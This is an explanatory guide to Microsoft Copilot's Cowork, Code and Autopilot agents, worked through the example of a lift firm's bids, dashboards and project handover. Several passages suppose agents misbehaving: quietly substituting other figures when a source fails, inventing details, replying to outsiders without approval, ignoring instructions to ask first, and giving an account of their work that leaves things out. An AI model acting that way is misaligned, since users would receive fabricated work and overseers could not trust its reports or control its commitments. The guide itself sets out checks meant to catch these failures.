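Cowork then plans the steps and loads the skills it needs. A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of work, such as writing Word documents, searching the organisation's files or arranging meetings. Microsoft's *Application card*, a technical description of Cowork from June, says each step appears in the conversation as Cowork carries it out. A side panel shows the progress and the files Cowork uses and produces. The bid manager can add a message while Cowork is working, pause it or cancel the task. It is worth watching the first few steps, when she can see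 if Cowork has opened the wrong proposal.

Firms can add their own skills. Each user can store up to 50, and one could hold the lift firm's rules for proposals, such as which certificates to mention. Microsoft does not check these skills, so a mistake in one will probably turn up in every document that relies on it. For sales staff, Microsoft offers a plugin with 19 skills, including one for proposal responses that can use customer records as well as Microsoft 365 data. If the firm's administrator has allowed the plugin, it's a better starting point than an empty prompt.

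Before Cowork sends an email, posts in Teams or schedules a meeting, it stops and shows a preview. The user can approve the action, cancel it or tell Cowork not to ask again about similar actions in the current conversation. Riskier actions carry a label showing the level of risk. The *Application card*'s safety section includes modifying files among the actions that need approval, but its step-by-step description mentions only sending, posting and scheduling. The bid manager would be wise to give Cowork copies of the old proposals, in case it changes one without asking.

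Microsoft's help pages list four statuses for a task: "In progress", "Needs user input", "Done" and "Failed". A task that needs the user's approval or an answer will wait, so it helps to check for "Needs user input" after leaving a task to run. Cowork saves the finished files in OneDrive and shows a preview in the conversation.

Cowork's reach is wide, but it has some limits that could affect the proposal:

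| Cowork can | Cowork cannot |
|---|---|
| Create and edit files in OneDrive and SharePoint | Delete files or folders there |
| Use files that the user uploads, up to 200 MB each | Look through the user's computer for files |
| Read emails, meetings, chats and files that the user may open | Read anything outside the user's permissions |
| Work with ordinary Office documents and PDFs | Read encrypted or rights-protected files |
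| Use outside services through plugins that the employer allows | Use those services without a connection |

Rights-protected files are the most likely to cause trouble. If the firm has protected its best proposal against copying, Cowork can't read it, and the draft will draw on weaker material. The ban on deletion is reassuring, but a bad edit can still do damage, and Microsoft's *Understand Cowork guardrails and limitations* warns that Cowork may misinterpret vague requests.

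Cowork can also use websites through Microsoft's Edge browser, for example to download an invoice from a supplier's portal. It does this on the user's own computer, which must stay awake until the task is finished.

Microsoft offers Cowork as a preview to people with a personal account and an eligible subscription. They cannot use it to post in Teams, search across an organisation or work with SharePoint files. For Cowork to use old proposals, someone running a small business from a personal account would have to upload them or keep them in OneDrive.

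According to the June description, Cowork keeps no memory from one conversation to the next. Projects, generally available since November, largely make up for that. A project holds instructions, files, chats and tasks on one subject, and Copilot searches it first before searching more widely. Setting one up takes a few minutes and is worthwhile for a two-week bid, because each new request then starts with the right proposals. Workspaces do something similar for a whole team. They are in Frontier, and Microsoft plans to release them worldwide in December.

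### Revising the document with colleagues

When Cowork delivers the Word document, the bid manager can open it next to the conversation. She can type in the document herself or ask for changes with a prompt such as "Make the opening more direct", an example from Microsoft's *Introducing Office in the new Microsoft Copilot app* (2026). In September, Deutscher's *Microsoft overhauls Copilot with new coding, document editing features* (2026) described a simpler arrangement, in which Chat showed the document so that people could change it by hand. The November release added full editing in Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

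Colleagues can work in the same file at the same time, whether they use the Copilot app or Word. They can see who else is there, leave comments and watch changes appear. There is only one file, so nobody has to merge Copilot's version with the engineer's. The file keeps its formatting, sharing permissions and earlier versions.

Working in a live file also risks overwriting someone else's edits. Suppose the engineer is correcting the answer about repair times when the bid manager asks Copilot to shorten the whole section. Her request could rewrite the sentence he has just corrected, and the new version might look reasonable to both of them. It is safer to ask for changes to a named paragraph while others are editing, and to leave sweeping changes until they have finished. If something goes wrong, the version history holds the earlier text.

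The price table is better done in Excel than in the Copilot app, because a wrong price is easy to overlook and expensive to honour, and Copilot's changes are easier to find in Excel. According to Microsoft's release notes for early November, Copilot's replies there now link to the sheets, tables, ranges and charts it has changed. A person still has to compare the figures with the price workbook.

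Users can finish the document in Word or stay in the Copilot app, whichever they find more convenient. Both programs edit the same file, and by this stage only proofreading and page breaks remain.

### Today and suggested tasks

The hospital group may send a correction to its request halfway through the two weeks, and the bid manager might miss it among her other emails. Microsoft designed the Today view for this kind of problem. It covers mail, calendar, Teams, meetings and Cowork tasks, and it picks out what needs attention and prepares drafts for the user to approve, without a prompt. It is still in private preview for selected Frontier customers, in the Copilot app and Outlook, and Microsoft says the design may change. Microsoft had also planned a version for Teams.

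People without Today can use Cowork for part of what it does. One of Cowork's suggested prompts is "Catch me up", and it has a skill for daily briefings, which it can run every morning on a schedule. For the bid, a narrower instruction would be more useful, such as a daily list of new messages from the hospital group. A scheduled task uses credits each time it runs, even if nobody reads the result, so it should have an end date.

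Frontier customers also see suggestions under the input box, such as preparing for tomorrow's customer call. Work IQ derives them from the user's email, meetings and chats. Clicking one starts Cowork immediately, which is convenient, but it does so before the user has specified which sources to use or how long the result should be. For the proposal, it is still better to start with a carefully written request.

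### How it goes wrong

Microsoft says that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were using Cowork by its general release in June, and nearly 80% by November. It also reports that Cowork has one of the highest satisfaction scores of any Copilot product. But a company counts as a user even if only a few employees have tried it, and satisfied customers can overlook errors.

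The *Application card* is more helpful because it lists what Microsoft considers a poor result: wrong recipients, skipped steps, unfinished tasks and unsupported claims. Microsoft tested Cowork on tasks such as writing emails and creating documents, and used language models to judge the results. Its account of these tests gives no scores, so customers cannot tell how often such errors occur. The account also predates the models that Cowork uses now.

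For the lift firm, the most likely error is that Copilot uses the wrong source. The three old proposals are similar, and Copilot may take a repair time or a price from the oldest. This mistake is hard to spot because the wording comes from a real company document. The best check is whether the answer cites a file and how old that file is. Naming the sources in the request helps, as does using a project that contains only current material. Administrators can also mark up to 100 SharePoint sites as authoritative, which raises their ranking in Copilot Search. Microsoft describes this setting only for search, so naming sources is still useful in Chat and Cowork.

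Models tend to invent details where the sources have a gap. If the hospital asks how many technicians work at night and no document contains the number, a model may make one up. Exact figures, names, dates and certificates deserve the most suspicion, especially when the answers around them are vague. The bid manager should open the file that Cowork names and look for the figure, because a model can cite a real file for a claim that the file doesn't support.

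Using Cowork for a simple question costs money without improving the answer. Users can recognize this when a request for one fact sets off a plan, a search and a document. They can cancel the task and ask Chat instead, or decline when Auto recommends Cowork for something small. Leaving the effort level on high after selecting it manually can also add cost without improving the answer. Chris Regan, whose company sells and manages Microsoft products, told Millward that some users reach their spending quota a week into the month and ask for more. He was describing enthusiastic use of agents, and did not say how much of it was unnecessary.

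Errors are hardest to catch in a document that looks finished. Since November, Cowork has been able to apply an organisation's colours, fonts and writing style from the first draft, so people can no longer recognise a rough draft by its appearance. "Done" means that Cowork has completed its steps, and the approval preview shows an email's contents without checking the facts. Microsoft advises treating everything Cowork writes as a draft, and says Cowork isn't intended for work that needs guaranteed accuracy without human review, such as legal filings.

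So the lift firm needs someone who knows the business to read all forty answers, and the bid manager should check the document against the original request to make sure none are missing. Before relying on Cowork for a live bid, the firm could also test it on an old request that staff have already answered, giving it only the documents they had at the time. Comparing its answers with the staff's would show which kinds of question it handles well, and how many of its errors a reader catches before seeing the staff's answers.

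## Building and sharing an application with Code

Every Monday, the lift firm's sales manager works out which service contracts are about to end, what they are worth and how much of that income the firm is likely to keep. He copies the figures into a new spreadsheet each week from a contracts workbook, some meeting notes and Power BI, Microsoft's program for business reports. Code suits jobs like this, which repeat the same calculation with new data. According to Millward, it can make interactive dashboards, widgets that stay on the desktop, automations and internal applications that run in the cloud.

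Code began to reach organisations in the Frontier program on 21 October, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Code* (2026), about three weeks later than planned. People who don't have it yet may be able to build applications in Cowork or in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents. Microsoft (2026) began to allow this in September.

### From a description to a working application

1. Describe the outcome. The sales manager writes what he needs to know, not which buttons he wants: "Show which service contracts end in the next 90 days, what each is worth per year and how much of that income we can expect to keep, by region." He also names the contracts workbook as the source.
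2. Answer Copilot's questions. It asks about things the description leaves open. One might be whether a three-month extension counts as a renewal. The answers become the rules the application calculates with, so he should keep a copy of them.
3. Let it draw on work data. Copilot uses Work IQ to look for requirements that the description missed. It could also pick up an outdated rule from an old email, so it's worth asking for a list of the requirements and their sources before going on.
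4. Refine the live preview. The preview is the working application, and he can change it by asking or by editing it directly. If he changes one thing at a time, he can tell which request altered a figure.
5. Run it locally or publish it. He can keep the project on his own computer and refresh it when he needs to, or publish it to Microsoft's cloud for colleagues.

Microsoft gives the example of a business leader who wants to close a revenue gap across several countries. Copilot builds a simulation that uses live data and recalculates as the leader tries different investments. Microsoft says the leader can do this "without a development budget or engineering experts". The example is an illustration, not a customer's result, and it doesn't include how long the work took or whether anyone checked the forecasts.

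### The software underneath

The language model in Code writes the program, but it needs the harness to open workbooks and run code. The harness also controls when the model is called and what it is sent, according to Microsoft's definition, quoted in Lubenheimer's *Copilot Studio Has Three Harnesses Now* (2026). For the dashboard, the harness might send the model the request and the workbook's column headings, run the code that comes back, and return any error message so the model can try again.

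Code and GitHub Copilot share this harness. Microsoft renamed it from the GitHub Copilot harness to the Microsoft Copilot harness on 28 October because so many of its other products now use it.

A harness can affect the result more than the choice of model. In internal tests on Copilot Studio, Microsoft (2026) compared the shared harness with its Standard harness, which follows the maker's rules. On the same tasks, the shared harness raised the pass rate by 10.8 percentage points with an OpenAI model and by 22.1 points with an Anthropic one. Changing the model made little difference. When a tool failed, agents kept trying in 84–91% of cases on the shared harness, but in fewer than 7% on the Standard harness.

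Microsoft ran these tests on its own software, and they did not cover Code. Still, they give some support to Nadella's view that models are becoming replaceable. An agent's persistence also carries a risk for people who don't read code. If the agent can't reach the Power BI report, it may use similar figures from somewhere else, and the dashboard will look just as finished.

New code can contain mistakes that damage files or expose data, so it is safer to run it in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to everything outside it. Most Microsoft teams that use the harness give every agent session its own sandbox, according to *Introducing the Microsoft Copilot SDK 2.0* (Nikoletich and Sanderson, 2026), which covers Copilot agents in general. Until November the harness always used a container, a common kind of sandbox, even for sessions that didn't need one. Users had to wait for the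 container to start, and costs rose quickly with the number of sessions. The new version lets many sessions share one runtime, but Nikoletich and Sanderson still consider a container essential for agents that compile code or run untrusted scripts.

A sandbox can only limit the damage that code does while running inside it. It won't correct a wrong formula, and it offers no protection if the user later runs the same code outside it with access to local files.

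When an application will be shared with other people, Copilot builds it on Managed Runtime. The maker doesn't have to rent a server or install anything, and colleagues sign in with their existing accounts through Entra, Microsoft's service for work accounts. Microsoft says anyone in the organisation with permission to see the underlying data can use the application.

That rule protects the data, but people may respond to it by sharing too much. Suppose a colleague can't use the dashboard because she has no access to the contracts workbook. The quickest solution is to share the whole workbook with her, including columns that the dashboard doesn't show, such as discounts for individual customers. It would be better to give the dashboard a separate list with only the columns it needs.

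Managed Runtime keeps the code in Git, the standard system for recording changes to software. The version history can restore an earlier version of the program, but not figures that someone has overwritten in the workbook. Microsoft's *Copilot Managed Runtime for Apps, Agents & Workflows* describes building, previewing and deploying as separate steps, so colleagues can keep using the published application while the maker works on the next version (Microsoft, *Copilot Managed Runtime is now generally available, with additional new preview features*, 2026).

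### Local or hosted, preview or code

| Choice | Good for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Run locally | A tool for one person, with no need to share it | The figures are only as recent as the last refresh |
| Publish on Managed Runtime | A tool that several colleagues need | Others will rely on it, and it may use credits |
| Stay in the preview | People who can judge the result by using it | The calculation stays out of sight |
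| Open the code | People who can read it, or know someone who can | A small edit can break something else |

The sales manager should start locally, because he will probably change his mind several times about what the dashboard should show, and those changes won't disturb anyone while he is the only user.

He can also ignore the code most of the time. But he can open it, so a colleague who programs could find the line that calculates the renewal rate. In App Builder, an earlier Microsoft tool for making applications from a description, makers could not see or change the code, and their applications could use only a fixed set of software components.

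Code also gives access to local files and to the terminal, a window for typing commands directly to the computer. Both are useful to people who understand the commands. Others are safer staying in the preview, because a mistaken command can do more harm than an error in a chart.

### When colleagues start to rely on it

After three weeks, two colleagues ask for the dashboard and the sales manager publishes it. Two months later, the whole department opens it every Monday, and the head of sales uses its forecast to decide how many technicians to hire.

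The dashboard needs testing and an owner before he publishes it, rather than when the department adopts it. Until he publishes it, he is the only one reading the figures, and he knows, for example, to allow for the contracts without an end date that the dashboard leaves out. His colleagues don't know about the omission and will assume the total covers every contract.

The most useful test is to recalculate a period for which the firm already knows the result. Here it might reveal a mistake in the renewal rate. Suppose the northern region kept 9 of its 10 expiring contracts last year (90%) and the southern region kept 40 of 80 (50%). A program could easily average the two percentages, ignoring the difference in size between the regions, and show a renewal rate of 70%. But the firm kept 49 of 90 contracts, which is about 54%. If 90 contracts worth $10,000 each are due to expire this year in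 the same proportions, the dashboard will forecast $630,000 of continuing income when $490,000 is more realistic. Nothing on the screen looks wrong, because 70% is a plausible rate and the arithmetic is correct.

A second person should do this recalculation in Excel without looking at the dashboard first. They should also test awkward cases, such as a region with no expiring contracts or a customer with lifts in two regions. If the firm has an agreed definition of the renewal rate in Power BI, the dashboard should use it. Millward reported that Microsoft said in September that it would soon connect Code to Fabric IQ, which contains such definitions, but only through Frontier at first.

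The owner answers questions about the figures, repeats the test after every change and decides when to retire the dashboard. The owner will usually be the person who built it, but a deputy should know where the rules and test results are.

Engineers should take over when a mistake or a breakdown would do more damage than the maker can repair. That is likely once the dashboard changes data in other systems, handles sensitive personal information, becomes indispensable to the department's work or starts to keep records of its own. If salespeople can type "customer has agreed to renew" into it, for example, those notes may exist nowhere else. Applications on Managed Runtime can store such records in SharePoint or in Dataverse, Microsoft's database for business applications. They can also use Fabric, though that option is still in preview.

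For the handover, the sales manager connects the project to a repository on GitHub, a shared store for the code and its change history. He then opens a pull request, a proposal to add his code that others can read and comment on before they accept it. He can mark it as a draft to show the engineers that it is not ready to accept. He should include the test results and the rules from his answers to Copilot, because the engineers can't tell from the code alone what it was supposed to do.

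A non-programmer can follow part of this process. For Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with New GitHub Copilot App* (2026), a journalist who doesn't code had GitHub Copilot add an "About" page to a web application. He found Copilot's plan easy to review because it named the files, explained the changes and kept to the feature he had asked for. Copilot then made the page, built the application without errors and opened a pull request. A successful build shows that the program can run, but a dashboard that builds without errors can still show the wrong renewal rate.

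The engineers have more ways to check the code in GitHub. In June, GitHub (2026) described a security review that Copilot can run and a feature that uses models from several families to critique the same code. Companies that use GitHub Enterprise, the version for large organisations, can also connect their own repositories to Managed Runtime. The dashboard then goes through the same review and release process as their other software.

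### Changing data and abandoned applications

A dashboard can be right when it is published and wrong a month later. If someone in accounts started entering monthly amounts in the column for annual contract values, the dashboard would show new contracts at a twelfth of their value, without an error message. Changes such as a renamed column or a moved workbook are less dangerous because they are more likely to break the dashboard visibly.

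The sales manager can make silent errors easier to spot by asking Code to display the date of the last refresh, the number of contracts loaded and their total value. If the firm has 900 contracts and the dashboard shows 740, 160 are missing. Whoever maintains the workbook also needs to know that the dashboard depends on it.

Applications also stay in use after the people who made them lose interest or leave. If the sales manager leaves the firm, his dashboard may run for months before anyone has to change it, and by then nobody may remember why it leaves out some contracts. Administrators can find the dashboard in their list of published applications, but the list doesn't show whether the forecast is still right.

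Microsoft can also abandon a tool, as it did with Power Apps Vibe, another product for making applications from a description. People could open their Vibe applications only until 30 November 2026. They can download the code and attach it to a prompt in Cowork or Copilot Studio, as Microsoft's *Migrate apps created from Power Apps Vibe* (2026) explains, but the agent then builds a new application. Someone has to test it again, because a rebuilt formula may differ from the original. Niiranen (2026) adds in *One environment only* that App Builder is gone too, and that by October 2027 Microsoft will delete all environments of Dataverse for Teams, a platform for small workplace applications from 2020.

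Such a change would be less disruptive for Code projects because the firm can store them in a GitHub repository that it controls. The source code would still be there if Microsoft replaced Code. But Managed Runtime provides the sign-in and data connections, so an engineer would have to rebuild those elsewhere.

### Security flaws in generated code

Veracode, a company that sells security testing, published a study of AI-written code in July 2025, the *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. Veracode gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks in Java, JavaScript, Python and C#. In each task, the model had to complete code that could be written either safely or with a known kind of flaw. Veracode scanned the results and found a security flaw in 45% of them. The flaw rate was highest for Java, at more than 70%, and ranged from 38% to 45% for the other languages. Larger models were not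 much safer than smaller ones.

The models did especially badly on cross-site scripting, failing 86% of the tasks that tested it. In this attack, someone hides a small program in ordinary text, and it runs in the browser of anyone who views the text. If the sales dashboard displayed messages from a customer form without making them safe first, an attacker could use the form to run a program in the salespeople's browsers. Requiring sign-in through Entra would not prevent this, because the salespeople would already be signed in.

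Veracode tested single pieces of code, whereas Code uses an agent that can run and correct its work. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 200 tasks from real open-source projects, all of which had led human programmers to write insecure code. An agent called SWE-agent, using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working solutions for 61% of the tasks, but only 10.5% of its solutions were secure. Adding hints about possible weaknesses to the request did not solve the problem.

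Neither study measures how often Code makes such mistakes. Both used tasks in which mistakes were likely and models several generations older than the current ones. Code may well do better, but the sales manager still can't judge his dashboard's security by trying it out, because most of the insecure solutions in the second study worked as requested.

This risk is small for a local dashboard that only reads one workbook. It grows when an application accepts text from outside the firm, stores personal data or can change records. An engineer should check the code of any such application before anyone publishes it.

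### Who should build the tools

Microsoft argues, with good reason, that the people closest to a problem often know exactly what would solve it. The sales manager knows that a three-month extension is not a real renewal, but a programmer would have to ask him. His dashboard is also too small a project for the IT department to prioritize, so without Code he would probably keep copying figures every Monday.

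Microsoft made much the same case for App Builder in October 2025. In VentureBeat's *Microsoft's Copilot can now build apps and automate your job*, Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna promised "no cliffs", meaning that people could move a simple application to a more powerful platform when it outgrew App Builder. Microsoft believed that staff could make most internal tools, such as approval processes and team dashboards, without the IT department.

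The usual objection is that organisations end up with software nobody maintains. Code makes this more likely because it removes the effort that used to limit the number of applications. A department could have thirty applications within a year, including several that calculate the renewal rate differently. Retiring App Builder and Power Apps Vibe adds to the problem because makers may have to rebuild applications they lost interest in long ago.

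Managed Runtime partly addresses this objection. In *Copilot as a platform*, Niiranen (2026) dismisses Microsoft's earlier application builders as little more than demonstrations, but thinks the company has now built something sensible behind the interface. He also sees a commercial motive, because Microsoft wants people to build with Copilot and use services it bills by usage. Microsoft will therefore do more to encourage new applications than to help customers get rid of old ones.

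The alternative is often a spreadsheet that nobody maintains either, with no version history and copies in a dozen inboxes. A published dashboard is better if someone looks after it. The firm could require every published application to have a named owner and an end date, which the owner can extend after repeating the test. If nobody extends it, the firm can take the application offline and keep the code in case someone needs it.

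## Setting up an Autopilot

Suppose the lift firm wins the hospital contract. It has four weeks to take over 36 lifts from the previous supplier, and the service manager has to make sure several people meet their deadlines. Cowork could make him a list of open tasks, but the list would be out of date as soon as someone changed a deadline. An Autopilot can follow the project for all four weeks.

A Cowork task ends when Cowork delivers the result, but an Autopilot has a continuing responsibility and may work on it for days or weeks (Quickenden, 2026, *Copilot Autopilot is coming…*). It runs in Microsoft's cloud, so it carries on after the service manager switches off his laptop. It can also fill in web forms there, whereas Cowork's browser work stops if the user's computer goes to sleep. An Autopilot remembers his priorities and preferences between conversations.

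An Autopilot has its own identity in the organisation, like an employee's account, which should help administrators tell its actions from the service manager's. It also doesn't need a new request each time it acts. If an engineer writes on Thursday that an inspection will be late, the Autopilot can respond that day, while a weekly Cowork task wouldn't process the message until its next run. For a fixed job, such as a Monday list of new faults, a scheduled Cowork task is enough and is easier to supervise.

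### From OpenClaw to Autopilot

OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, can run continuously, remember what its owner is working on, use tools and take actions. Autopilot grew out of Microsoft's experiments with it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft’s new Copilot app adds coding and an always-on Autopilot agent*, who cites GeekWire. An early version was called Clawpilot, according to Sutheesh (2026), in *Microsoft Scout*.

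By June it had become Scout, which still depended partly on the user's computer. *Microsoft launches Scout personal agent for 365 work* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that a desktop app let Scout use the browser and local files. CXM (2026) reported that Microsoft was also giving OpenClaw some of its own tools for checking whether an agent follows an organisation's policies.

When Microsoft renamed the agent in September, it also moved it to the cloud, so instructions written for Scout can be out of date. For example, Microsoft's guide to Scout explains how to search local files, but an Autopilot that runs only in the cloud has no access to a folder on someone's laptop. Administrators can choose whether Autopilots may also work on company-managed devices.

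A firm that wants more control over the software could run OpenClaw itself, but would need people who can maintain it. In mid-November, OpenClaw Enterprise, the edition with company controls, was still meant only for internal pilots.

### Writing the instructions

Autopilot requires membership in the Frontier program, a Copilot licence, usage-based billing and certain security controls, according to Microsoft's *Autopilot rolling out in Frontier*. Even eligible customers are getting it gradually.

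Once he has access, the service manager selects "Create your Autopilot" in the Copilot app, chooses its appearance, names it and picks from a list of suggested goals (Microsoft, *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent*, 2026). The Autopilot then looks at his commitments, working habits and the people he works with, and proposes a plan. It starts work when he approves the plan. He should read the plan slowly before approving it, because a wrong name or date will affect the work that follows.

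It helps to write the instructions before opening the app:

| Decision | For the hospital contract |
|---|---|
| Name | Handover Assistant |
| Role | Follow deadlines and report to the service manager; do not direct the engineers |
| Goal | Get a clear answer about each deadline before it arrives |
| Channels to watch | The Teams channel for the handover, plus the workbook that contains the plan |
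| May do alone | Remind the people named in the workbook; write a summary every Friday |
| Needs approval | Messages to the hospital or suppliers, changes to dates, meetings, orders |

A plain name is better than a human one, since colleagues should know at once that they are dealing with software. In September Microsoft said users would assign the Autopilot a role, but the set-up steps it published in November mention only appearance, name and goals. Users can put the role in the first sentence of the goal.

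If the Autopilot watches one channel instead of all his messages, it is less likely to make mistakes such as treating a casual "we should do that by Friday" about another customer as a deadline.

Deciding what the Autopilot may do alone is harder. Constantin quotes Jacob Andreou, the head of Copilot, as saying that the best long-running agents stand out for their "autonomy and flexibility", and that these qualities also make them "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin". The service manager has a smaller version of this problem. If he has to approve every reminder, he might as well send them himself, but if the Autopilot never needs his approval, he may learn of a promise to the hospital only when the hospital mentions it. A good rule is to let it act alone when a short apology would be enough to put a mistake right.

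He also needs to ask the administrator about auto-approval, a setting that lets agents act without a person's consent. Telling an Autopilot to ask first doesn't guarantee that it will, because it could misread the instruction. In Microsoft's demonstration, an Autopilot took receipts from an inbox, entered them in an expenses website and checked with its user before submitting the form. A firm's own settings may not produce the same pause.

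### A vague goal and a precise one

"Keep the hospital project on track" sounds clear to a person who knows the project. It doesn't tell an Autopilot what counts as off track, whom to ask or when to stop. The service manager could write this instead:

"You track the deadlines for the hospital handover. Until 5 February, check the four deadlines in the handover workbook every morning. Three working days before each one, ask the person named beside it whether they will meet it. If they haven't answered by noon the next day, tell me. Call a task finished only if you can link to the file or message that proves it. Every Friday at 2 p.m., send me the status of all four, with sources. Ask me before you change a date or write to anyone outside the firm."

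He can check whether the Autopilot has followed each of these sentences, which he can't do with "on track". He would probably discover how the Autopilot had interpreted that phrase when something went wrong.

The Friday summary is what Microsoft calls a routine, a job that the Autopilot repeats. Microsoft's example is a daily email on the status of a product launch. A daily email would be too much for four deadlines, and he would soon stop reading it.

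Vague goals do less harm when only the user sees the result. Quickenden suggests "Keep me on top of the things that need my attention this week," which is a reasonable way to try out an Autopilot, provided it sends nothing to anyone else. If it picks the wrong things, the user loses a few minutes and learns what to specify.

### How colleagues address it

Colleagues can mention the Autopilot in Teams and Outlook as they would a person. For example, an engineer could type an @ sign and its name in the project channel, then ask which lifts are still waiting for inspection. According to Quickenden's *New Copilot* (2026), people can also mention it in documents. In a Microsoft demonstration, an Autopilot drafted a document about a decision and booked a call for the group after one mention in a Teams conversation.

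This is convenient, but colleagues may start giving it work. If one engineer asks for fewer reminders and another asks it to move the inspection date, the Autopilot has to reconcile their requests with the service manager's. Before it starts, he should post a short note in the channel saying that anyone may ask it about dates but only he can change them. Colleagues should also assume that he may see what they tell it.

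Microsoft also uses "autopilot" for another kind of agent, which organisations can build themselves on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers. *Autopilots* (Baeke, 2026) describes building one that reads and summarises documents. It has a mailbox that people can email, a Teams account, a manager and a place on the organisation chart. According to Microsoft (2026), a developer has to build such an agent and an administrator has to approve it before a manager can "hire" it. The service manager's personal Autopilot requires no programming, and what is written about the other kind, such as being able to email it directly, may not apply to his.

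### Four weeks on the hospital project

The work starts on Monday 11 January. The workbook lists four deadlines: insurance certificates on 15 January, a lift inspection on 22 January, a spare parts order on 27 January, and connection of the lifts' emergency phones on 5 February.

On Tuesday the Autopilot messages the office administrator about the certificates. She posts a link to them, and Friday's summary lists the task as finished. The service manager opens the file and sees that one certificate expires on 31 January, a week before the contract begins. The Autopilot followed his instructions, which required only that the file exist. He asks the insurer for a new certificate and adds a rule that every certificate must be valid on the day the contract starts.

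In the second week, an engineer replies that two lifts are in constant use and can't be inspected until Tuesday 26 January. The Autopilot asks the service manager to approve the new date. He agrees, but sees that it leaves only one day before the order for parts. He has the engineer order the common parts immediately and notes in the workbook that the rest of the order depends on the inspection. That note gives the Autopilot a better chance of spotting a similar conflict itself.

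In the third week, the parts order goes out on time, and the Autopilot collects the open questions for a meeting with the hospital. Herrera says an Autopilot can prepare this kind of material, track decisions and remind colleagues.

On Tuesday of the last week, the Autopilot asks about the emergency phones. The technician says they will be ready, and on Friday he posts the record of a test call from each lift. The service manager saves the final summary and ends the goal. If he left it running, it might keep asking about finished work, and its use would still cost money.

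Each Friday he should spend about a quarter of an hour on these checks:

- Compare the dates in the summary with the workbook and with the hospital's latest messages.
- Open the evidence for anything newly marked as finished.
- Look at what the Autopilot has sent and who received it.
- Ask it who is responsible for each task and what it has been told to do, and correct anything out of date.
- Deal with requests for approval, and take away any permission that has caused trouble.

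The Autopilot's account of its work may leave something out. If a message or change looks odd, the firm's administrator can look for it in the audit records.

### How it goes wrong over time

An Autopilot can build on a mistake for weeks, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually affects one answer. If the Autopilot's first few summaries are right, the user looks at its work less and less often.

An Autopilot's memory can become outdated. Suppose the buyer who orders the parts moves to another department before the reminder about the order is due. The service manager changes the name in the workbook, but the Autopilot's memory still lists her as the buyer, so the reminder goes to her. She ignores it because it's no longer her job, and her successor never receives it. Telling the Autopilot to take names from the workbook every time would reduce this risk.

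Reminders can also reach the wrong people even when the Autopilot uses the right channel. If the firm invites hospital staff into the project channel halfway through the project, the customer can see the Autopilot's blunt question about a late inspection. Whenever someone joins the channel, the service manager should reconsider what the Autopilot may post there.

Small errors are harder to notice once they have spread. Suppose an engineer writes that the north building is finished, meaning 20 of the 36 lifts, and the Autopilot records the whole inspection as complete. Friday's summary repeats this, the parts order covers only the faults found in 20 lifts, and the notes for the hospital meeting list everything as ready. The three documents look reliable because they are consistent, but they all rest on one misread message. The Autopilot should therefore build each summary from the workbook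 and the original messages, not from last week's summary. Asking for a count, such as "20 of 36 lifts", instead of "complete" would also expose the mistake.

An agent's promises to outsiders can cost the most. If the phone company asks whether its technician can come on Thursday evening, the service manager's agent might reply, "Yes, that works." The reply is polite and plausible, but the phone company has every reason to treat it as the firm's word, and the firm would then have to pay someone overtime to let the technician in.

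Requiring approval helps only if the user reads each draft before approving it. At Ignite, Microsoft showed an Autopilot called Sebastian that had prepared 40 replies in Teams and queued them for its user to edit. Checking them at one minute each would take 40 minutes. A busy person will be tempted to approve the last 30 unread, so it's better to limit the Autopilot to a few important drafts.

### What early testers found

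Few people have published accounts of using Autopilot. Frontier customers began to get it on 17 November, so by 5 December none of them could have used it through a four-week project. Only people in the earlier private preview have had it longer.

Most first-hand accounts are about Scout. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Scout agent opens a new category of always-on Autopilots* quotes Microsoft as saying that, in its own employees' use, Scout was taking on coordination and bringing up risks earlier. Microsoft gave no figures and was launching the product at the time.

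Sutheesh, who had used the agent for months by June, was enthusiastic and thought it felt like a new tool instead of another variation on Copilot. But he had to keep updating his guide because new versions came out about once a week and settings kept changing. TestingCatalog's *Early look Microsoft rolls out Scout AI agent to Frontier users* reported that giving the agent a personality seemed to make only a slight difference.

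These accounts describe an agent that ran partly on the user's computer, but they don't measure how often it sent a wrong reminder or forgot a change. Quickenden's November article relies largely on what Microsoft showed at Ignite. Herrera reported in September that a broad release would depend on how testers rated the new tools, so Microsoft has a reason to collect evidence about these errors, though it may not publish it.

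For now, the lift firm should keep its ordinary calendar reminders during the first project. The service manager can then count the deadlines the Autopilot misses or gets wrong, and a missed one won't leave the hospital with lift emergency phones that don't work.

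## Limiting what Copilot can read and do

The service manager's Autopilot needs one workbook and one Teams channel, but the lift firm has thousands of other files. Which of these Copilot can find depends mostly on permissions that people set before the firm bought Copilot. Microsoft's basic rule is that Copilot shows users only the organisation's data that they have permission to view. Cowork has the same limits, so it can't open a file for the bid manager that she couldn't open herself.

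An Autopilot differs slightly because it has its own identity. Millward reports that it stays within the organisation's permissions and boundaries, which is vaguer than the rule for Chat. The administrator should check what the Autopilot's account can open rather than assume it has the same access as the service manager.

### When too many people can open a file

Suppose the office administrator saved a salary spreadsheet on a SharePoint site open to everyone in the firm. Nobody noticed, because nobody had a reason to look there. Then an apprentice asks Copilot what a senior engineer earns, and it replies with names and figures from the spreadsheet.

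Copilot has followed the rule, because the apprentice could always have opened the file. Without Copilot, though, he would have had to know it existed or find it by chance. Many firms have relied on this obscurity without realising it, and a tool that searches everything at once removes it. If the bid manager asks Cowork to estimate labour costs for the hospital, it might even copy individual salaries into a document that then goes to the customer.

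The security company PromptArmor lists three common causes: Teams memberships that people no longer need, SharePoint sites open to the whole organisation, and OneDrive files that anyone with the link can open. For example, an engineer who used to work in sales may still belong to the team that discusses discounts. Microsoft's rule also covers the permissions of people from other organisations who share a Teams channel with the firm.

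### Three tools and the order to use them in

Microsoft divides the controls among several products, and their names say little about what they do. An administrator will mainly need three:

| Tool | What it is for | A question it can answer for the lift firm |
|---|---|---|
| Entra | Identity: the accounts of people and agents, and what they may sign in to | Can the handover agent still get in after 5 February? |
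| Purview | Data: confidentiality labels, rules for sensitive material and records of use | Which files did Cowork use for the hospital proposal? |
| Agent 365 | Agents: a register of them, with their owners, tools and activity | Who is responsible for an agent that nobody recognises? |

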